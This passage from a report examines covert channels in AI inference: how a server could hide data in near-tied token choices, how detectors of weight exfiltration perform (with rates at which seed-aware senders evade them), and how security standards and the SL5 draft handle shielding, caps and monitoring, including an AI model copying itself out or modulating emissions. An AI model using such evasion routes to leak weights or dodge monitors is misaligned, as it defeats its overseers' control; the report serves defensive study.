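where ℓᵢ is the model's score for the token, *T* is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number derived from the seed. A checker with the same model, settings and seed can work out which token the server should have chosen. The checker can run the prompt and answer through the model in one prefill pass instead of generating the text again, which typically uses the hardware three to five times more efficiently.

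Answers to the same request don't always match, even when nobody is cheating, because computers round numbers, which makes the result depend on the order of additions. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one is chosen, so a cheater can hide data by choosing between them.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, measured how much data a server could hide in its choice of tokens. For each token, their method estimates the likelihood that an honest server with the same seed would have chosen it. They then counted how many tokens the checker would accept at each position. If it would accept four, for example, the choice can carry at most 2 bits.

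They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, acceptable answers could carry less than 0.5 per cent of the information that unchecked answers could. A theft that would otherwise take a day would therefore take more than 200 days. The false-positive rate is unclear, because the abstract gives it as below 1 per cent and the main text as 0.01 per cent.

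The result limits what a sender can leak undetected on ordinary prompts, but Rinberg and colleagues leave open how many near-ties an attacker could create with specially chosen prompts. They also studied a company defending itself against a thief who had taken over one of its servers, so they could assume that the company's logs and checking server could be trusted. That assumption isn't safe under a treaty, where the company itself is a suspect. The gateway's hashes would help by preventing the operator from changing its records later.

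A 200-fold reduction is also much less reassuring in a very large data centre. Cankaya and colleagues convert the result to about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 processors each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is 8,000 times a physical limit of 5 kilobits per second, though it is a worst case in which every processor runs at full capacity and the operator controls all the answers.

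The same checks can reveal whether an operator ran the model it declared. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rounding alone can explain the differences between an answer and the checker's calculation. According to Rinberg and colleagues, the method can detect 4-bit compression of a model's weights almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Without such a check, an operator could serve customers a version that needs less computing power and use the spare capacity for secret work.

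### When honest answers don't match

An inspector who recomputes a model's answers can't treat every mismatched token as cheating. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) found that recomputing honest answers from four models changed 0.4 to 1.75 per cent of tokens. Depending on the model, 41 to 87 per cent of answers contained at least one mismatch.

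Their detector gives more weight to mismatches that rounding is unlikely to cause. If the expected token was far ahead of the runner-up, a small numerical difference shouldn't have changed the winner. The detector starts with an evidence score of 1 and multiplies it after each answer by

1 + λ(A − q)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch where the expected token led by more than a set margin, and 0 otherwise. The value *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch, and λ, which depends only on earlier answers, controls how strongly the score responds. The detector averages seven such scores, each with a different margin.

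For honest traffic, the multiplier averages at most 1, so the chance that the combined score ever reaches the alarm threshold of 200 is at most 0.5 per cent, however long the inspector watches. A mistaken estimate of *q* adds at most another 0.5 per cent, so the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 1 per cent. This guarantee holds only if the mix of prompts, the model and the serving system stay as they were when the inspector set up the detector. An operator who can choose the prompts could break that assumption.

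The researchers tested senders who knew the seed and senders who did not. For each test, they simulated 1,000 sequences of 250 answers by resampling a smaller collection.

| Sender and model | Hidden bits per token | Sequences detected |
|---|---|---|
| No seed, all four models | 0.10–0.18 | 100% |
| Knows seed, Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Knows seed, Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Knows seed, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 45.9% |
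| Knows seed, OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Knows seed, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

A treaty-breaking operator would normally know the seed, so it could confine its messages to near-ties. Watching more than 250 answers might expose some of these senders, but a sender whose mismatches follow the same pattern as an honest operator's produces no excess mismatches to detect. At 0.030 bits per token, the 200,000-processor cluster could still leak about 12 megabits per second.

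Even 250 answers could secretly carry eight encryption keys. The mismatch counts for Qwen3-30B-A3B suggest that its honest answers averaged about 280 tokens. At that length, 250 answers could carry roughly 2,100 hidden bits.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tried raising an alarm at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' classifier labels dangerous. This rule flagged 98 to 100 per cent of honest sequences and missed every sender who lacked the seed. Rinberg and colleagues had left the choice of alarm rule to the security team, so the failure doesn't disprove their limit on leakage, but it does mean that an inspector can't base an accusation directly on the classifier's token labels.

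Exact recomputation would avoid this problem. Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that common serving software can give reproducible results without slower settings. The inspector needs a record of details such as the batch size, and the software must avoid certain operations whose order can vary. Cankaya also reproduced the results of several kinds of NVIDIA processor in software, so the inspector may not need identical hardware.

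The software is a proof of concept, and Cankaya has not optimised it for speed. Exact recomputation might also leave a small channel if the operator could choose a batch size that settles a near-tie the way it wants. An agreement would then need to restrict the choice of batch size as well as require a record of it.

### Compromised chips and curious inspectors

The operator and the inspector could each have tampered with the equipment they supply. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding any circuits, which makes the change extremely difficult to find. Cankaya therefore advises against trying to build a single processor that rival governments both trust.

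In Cankaya's proposal, at least three computers recheck the sampled records inside the operator's building. The operator, the inspector and a third party each trust a different one, and all three must agree before any result leaves the room. Each computer can give the heavy calculations to an ordinary AI processor without sending it the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised processor can't pass the check by copying that answer.

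This protection depends on the computers not sharing a weakness. Cankaya's design is a working draft that leaves open how to install and power the equipment securely.

The operator also needs protection from the inspector. A hash hides data only if the data is hard to guess. If each message contained one token in a predictable format, an inspector could hash all 200,000 or so possible messages and use the results to read every answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip might recover plausible sequences of up to six tokens within a month. They suggest putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

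The room where computers recheck the work is a greater risk, because the inspector's equipment there handles the operator's secrets directly. A corrupted computer could leak one bit by deliberately giving a wrong result, since the inspector would notice that no verdict came out. The inspector and the operator would need to agree on how many such faults to tolerate. Cankaya warns that even a few bits could matter, so this room needs stricter shielding than the rest of the data centre.

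### Secret work that needs little bandwidth

Limits on communication are least effective when the operator can do useful work inside one enclosure. An enclosure with eight racks of 72 processors each holds 576 processors, which can exchange data freely without crossing the boundary. They could train a small model, and the operator would need a covert channel only to send out the result, which might be a short research finding.

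Training a larger model across several enclosures would require more communication. Machines usually exchange updates after every training step. For a model with 70 billion parameters, sending one full update at 16 bits per parameter would take about seven years at 5 kilobits per second. MIRI therefore considers such channels useless for ordinary synchronised training.

But the survey also says that an attacker could train with far less communication and only a moderate loss of performance. With each update compressed a thousandfold, sending one would take about 2.6 days for the 70-billion-parameter model and less than an hour for a model with one billion parameters. The survey doesn't establish how well a model would learn under those conditions, so its target of a few kilobits per second may be too high to prevent secret training.

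An inspector can also check whether the declared work accounts for the machines' computing capacity. Cankaya suggests adding memory wipes. The inspector fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that has kept a secret model won't have room for all the data. Wiping the working memory of a large group of machines might take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives would take hours. The engineering firm Amodo Design has begun experiments. A wipe would erase a partly trained model unless the operator had saved a copy elsewhere, so inspectors would also have to open servers and look for undeclared drives.

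## What written security standards require

A standard can require an operator to close a channel, measure it, limit its rate or detect its use. The US Defense Department's 1985 Orange Book combined all four, and its advice depended on how fast the channel was.

### Rules based on a channel's speed

The Orange Book sorted computer systems for classified information into classes, with A1 the highest. Starting at class B2, developers had to search for covert storage channels, in which one program changes something that another can read, and work out the maximum data rate of each. They also had to test whether their methods of slowing the channels worked. Class B3 added timing channels, and A1 required formal methods of analysis.

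The Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books* reproduces the guideline that says how fast is too fast.

| Maximum rate | Guidance |
|---|---|
| Above 100 bits per second | Too fast for a system that anyone calls secure |
| 1 to 100 bits per second | Tolerable if slowing the channel would hurt performance too much, but administrators should be able to audit its use |
| 0.1 to 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings, with the ability to audit where possible |
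| Below 0.1 bits per second | No action |

The top figure was roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time. According to the standard, a system should not be called secure if it could leak information as fast as a common device normally produced it.

Gligor's guide to the rules, in the same Federation of American Scientists collection, gives a simple estimate of a channel's rate when each use carries one bit:

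rate = 1 / (time to read + time to set + 2 × time to switch programs)

One of the guide's examples uses the inode table, in which a Unix system keeps information about its files. Reading a bit takes 12.1 ms on average, setting it takes 3.05 ms, and the two switches between processes take 3 ms each. That adds up to 21.15 ms per bit, or about 47 bits per second, so the developer should slow the channel or provide a way to audit it. Another channel, which used directories, carried about half a bit per second and could be left unchanged if administrators could audit it. These estimates assume no noise or interference from other programs. Gligor also advised developers to consider what several channels could carry together, which the Orange Book did not require.

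The bit rates were only advice, but a system had to be able to audit events that somebody could use to exploit a storage channel, and its documentation had to give the rate of any known storage channel that the audit would miss. At B3, the system also had to alert an administrator when suspicious events passed a threshold, and stop them in the least disruptive way if they continued.

This early detection-based rule allowed a fairly fast channel to stay open if an administrator could find out that someone had used it. Gligor explained why such use is difficult to detect. An auditor has to identify both the sender and the receiver, but the same system call may send on one channel, receive on another, or do innocent work. The audit also can't recover a message that the sender encrypted. Gligor considered auditing impractical for some timing channels.

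He also noted that an attacker may prefer a noisy channel to a clean one, because auditors are more likely to correctly recognise use of the clean one. A rule that ranks channels by maximum rate can therefore direct attention to the channel a cautious attacker would avoid.

Gligor found no specific policy that justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second. In one of his examples, a channel carrying 10,000 bits per second is a negligible threat to a large archive of satellite images, because less than 0.2 per cent of the archive could leak in an hour. In another, 0.1 bits per second is too fast for encryption keys that last eight hours. He wanted the officials who approve each system to set limits for its particular threats.

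### From fixed rates to optional ones

The Defense Department cancelled the Orange Book in 2002. NIST now describes the book's series as outdated and keeps it only for historical purposes. The Orange Book's successor is the Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international framework for evaluating product security. Its current edition dates from 2022.

The Common Criteria set no bit rates, but they provide a catalogue from which whoever writes a product's security requirements can choose. The options include limiting forbidden information flows to a stated capacity, eliminating some or all of them, and monitoring flows that exceed a stated capacity. Early versions also had a separate covert-channel analysis for evaluators to carry out. Version 3 dropped it and left covert channels to the general search for vulnerabilities. A certificate therefore gives little information about covert channels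 unless the product's written requirements mention them.

US federal agencies choose their security measures from another catalogue, NIST's SP 800-53. NIST published Revision 5 in 2020 and updated it in August 2025. The catalogue's SC-31 control requires an organisation to identify possible covert storage or timing channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth. But CSF Tools' *SC-31* shows that none of NIST's baselines (ready-made sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems) includes it, so an organisation has to add it deliberately.

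Open Security Architecture's *SC-31 Covert Channel Analysis* lists three optional additions: testing which channels someone could exploit, reducing their maximum bandwidth to values the organisation chooses, and measuring some of the channels in the system's working environment. The Aerospace Corporation's *SC-31(3)* quotes the third in full. Unlike the Orange Book, SC-31 has no rule about auditing a channel's use. SP 800-53 covers auditing in other controls, which aren't specific to covert channels.

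NIST recommends covert channel analysis where information might cross between security domains, for example when a system holds export-controlled data and connects to outside networks. A language-model service could treat each customer as a separate domain. A thorough analysis should then find that two customers could communicate secretly by using a shared prompt cache as a timing channel. An attacker can probe the same channel to get information from a customer who isn't cooperating, so the analysis would also identify the route for that attack.

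### Leaks from chips and equipment

SP 800-53 covers electromagnetic leaks in a different control, PE-19. An optional addition requires organisations to follow national policies on emissions, including those of the former US TEMPEST programme. TEMPEST uses shielding, filtered power supplies and similar methods to stop eavesdroppers from reading the signals equipment gives off. NIST's baselines also leave out PE-19.

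FIPS 140-3, a US standard from March 2019, covers cryptographic modules, which are the chips, devices and programs that perform encryption. It adopts the requirements of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790, and has four security levels. At Level 2, a hardware module must have seals or coatings that show if someone has opened it. This rule relies on detection, so it protects the keys only if somebody inspects the seals or coatings. Level 3 also requires the module to respond to an opened cover by erasing its secrets.

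The standard also has a section on non-invasive attacks, in which an attacker measures power draw, emissions or timing without opening the module. But as of 2025, NIST had approved no tests for that section, so a module could pass at Level 3 without anyone testing it for leakage.

ISO/IEC 17825 is the international standard for such tests. The 2016 edition used a form of TVLA, the t-test method, to judge whether symmetric ciphers resisted power and electromagnetic attacks. Whitnall and Oswald's criticisms concern that edition, which ISO replaced in 2024.

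Both standards protect the secrets inside an encryption module, but they don't cover what the size and timing of encrypted messages reveal about the text. A chatbot provider could use a validated module that leaks nothing about its keys and still reveal the length of every token to a passive observer.

### A draft standard for protecting model weights

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart and colleagues, combines a cap on outgoing data with shielding and alarms. It is a preliminary draft, version 0.1 of March 2026, and no law requires anyone to follow it. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as a project inside a non-profit. The draft acknowledges contributions from senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI but states that this doesn't mean they endorse it.

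The draft takes its name from a 2024 RAND report that set out five levels of security for AI companies. Level 5 should plausibly stop the most important operations of the most capable states. The draft focuses on measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips, so that companies can reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029 if they choose to.

The draft's threat model assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for several years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. The draft lists side channels among the attackers' methods. It also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider, although this version has no measures specific to that threat.

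The draft is intended mainly for a company close to automating AI research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. The protected network therefore has no connection to outside networks, and nothing on it is open to the public. This keeps out attackers who would probe the system through an ordinary customer account, but as a result the draft doesn't address how to serve such customers safely.

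Inside that network, weight enclaves isolate the machines that use the model's weights directly. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively there. Experiments written by AI models run elsewhere on the protected network, in confined environments with limited privileges.

Hardware limits how much data can leave each enclave. The draft treats this cap as the last line of defense if monitoring fails. A company should choose a rate that makes stealing the weights infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the model's size. The draft gives no figure for the cap and lists specific thresholds among its open questions.

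The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave, and the draft calls for other controls when they aren't. To keep legitimate traffic low, it suggests removing a model's written reasoning before its answers leave the enclave, or combining results. A model inside could also send out only an outline of an experiment for a less capable model to carry out. This would save bandwidth, but the outline may be a valuable research idea, and a cap sized for weights would let it through. The outline would still be inside the isolated network, though in a part with looser rules about code.

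The draft also calls for monitoring traffic patterns and searching for messages hidden in ordinary data. The NIST control it adapts requires tests of whether data can escape, but the draft doesn't specify how often to run them.

### Shielding, alarms and their numbers

The draft's building requirements borrow from ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive information. Protected areas need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, protection against acoustic eavesdropping, TEMPEST shielding, and power supplies that hide changes in the equipment's load. The draft forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones in these areas. The table lists the main figures.

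| Measure | Figure in the draft |
|---|---|
| Outbound traffic from a weight enclave | None yet |
| Shielding of racks that process protected models | 100 decibels, from 1 kHz to 10 GHz |
| Response to an intrusion alarm | 5 minutes if secret material is in the open, 15 if it is in approved containers |
| Encryption devices on each link between sites | At least two, from different suppliers, each at FIPS 140-3 Level 3 or higher |
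| Authorised people present in a protected area | Two at all times |
| New background checks for the most trusted staff | Every 13 months |

Shielding of 100 decibels reduces a signal's power by a factor of 10 billion. MIRI calculated that a signal in a radio channel one gigahertz wide must be about 62 decibels below the noise to carry no more than 1 kilobit per second. With this shielding, a signal would meet that target if its unshielded power were no more than 38 decibels above the noise, or about 6,000 times the noise power.

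One reason for the shielding is that an advanced AI model might vary a machine's emissions to send messages. The 100-decibel figure doesn't cover frequencies above 10 GHz, and metal racks alone won't stop signals that leave through power cables or cooling pipes. The paper also leaves open whether every rack needs that much shielding.

The alarm times apply to people breaking in. The draft gives no target for how quickly the company should notice a covert channel.

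Ordinary secure rooms need protected conduits, which resist or detect physical access, only for unencrypted traffic. The draft requires a weight enclave to use them also for encrypted traffic that leaves the protected area. This makes it harder for a passive observer to tap the line. But the draft doesn't require padding or fixed timing, so an observer who did tap a link might still learn something from the pattern of traffic.

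Under the draft, chips have to meet requirements that current products don't. An AI processor should control access to its own memory, encrypt its connections to other processors and detect tampering. It should also resist composition attacks, in which a compromised host computer combines several permitted operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. One proposed solution is for the processor to check that operations run in an approved order. The draft warns that companies have to negotiate such features with manufacturers years in advance.

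The draft adapts selected controls from SP 800-53, but not SC-31. A company could therefore follow the draft without listing its covert channels or estimating their rates, even though that information would show whether the cap had been bypassed. Later versions may fill this gap, because the full standard is meant to build on existing US government requirements.

Companies would also assess themselves. A company's security chief or site manager can approve a building, whereas the government itself approves the rooms used for its secrets. The paper leaves open how much assurance self-certification provides.

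### What the standards ask of inference services

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of data centres that train frontier models. It concludes that these standards rarely recommend strong enough emissions controls outside classified settings. It also warns that ordinary monitoring tools may not keep up with the traffic inside a training cluster.

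The report recommends adapting SP 800-53's high-impact baseline for use until an AI-specific standard exists. That baseline omits SC-31 and PE-19, so a data centre that adopted it unchanged would have no duty to look for covert channels or limit emissions. The analysis covers only training sites with a single owner and tenant, so it leaves out leaks between customers of a shared service.

ETSI, a European standards body, covers a wider range of AI systems in TS 104 223 (2025) and the European standard that followed it, EN 304 223. Developers who offer an API must control attacks through it, and one suggested method is to limit how often customers can use the model. Such a limit would slow someone guessing an unknown prompt, but would hardly affect someone checking for a known one.

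Anthropic's published security measures include limits on outgoing bandwidth, but these limits are meant to protect model weights, not customers' prompts. Providers that padded their messages or separated their caches did so after researchers reported leaks to them, and none of the documents discussed here specifically required those changes.

The table shows which attackers each document addresses. Here the passive observer may be watching a network or using a sensor near the equipment.

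| Document | What it asks for | Passive observer | Active prober | Inside sender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange Book (cancelled) | Measuring and the ability to audit, with advice on rates | No | Indirectly | Yes |
| Common Criteria | Whatever the author of the requirements selects | Optional | Optional | Optional |
| SP 800-53, SC-31 | Measuring, with optional caps | No | Indirectly | Yes |
| SP 800-53, PE-19 | Reducing emissions | Nearby sensors only | No | Electromagnetic signals only |
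| FIPS 140-3 | Evidence of tampering and resistance to it | No approved leakage tests as of 2025 | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 17825 | Testing encryption modules for leaks | Measurements of the module only | No | No |
| SL5 draft | Shielding, a cap and monitoring | Sensors and cable taps | Kept out by isolation | Yes |
| ETSI requirements | Control of access through APIs | No specific rule | Rate limits | No specific rule |
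| 2026 gap analysis (not a standard) | Better control of emissions, among other things | Emissions only | Outside its scope | Insiders in general |

The largest gap is that the standards don't limit what one customer may learn about another. The Orange Book's bit rates wouldn't fill this gap. Suppose a shared cache let a prober test one known document every 20 seconds. The cache would leak at most 0.05 bits per second, which is below the guideline's threshold for any action, yet a single answer could reveal that a rival was working on a particular contract. A suitable rule would limit the prober's advantage in a two-world test or require separate caches.

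The standards have a similar gap for network traffic. TLS 1.3, the current version of the encryption protocol, allows padding but leaves the amount to the application. None of the documents in the table specifies how much padding a chatbot provider should add or how it should time its messages.

The Orange Book required the ability to audit, FIPS 140-3 requires visible signs of tampering, and the SL5 draft sets response times for alarms, but none of them specifies a minimum probability of detecting an attempted attack. An operator would need that figure to judge whether the risk of being caught will deter an attacker.
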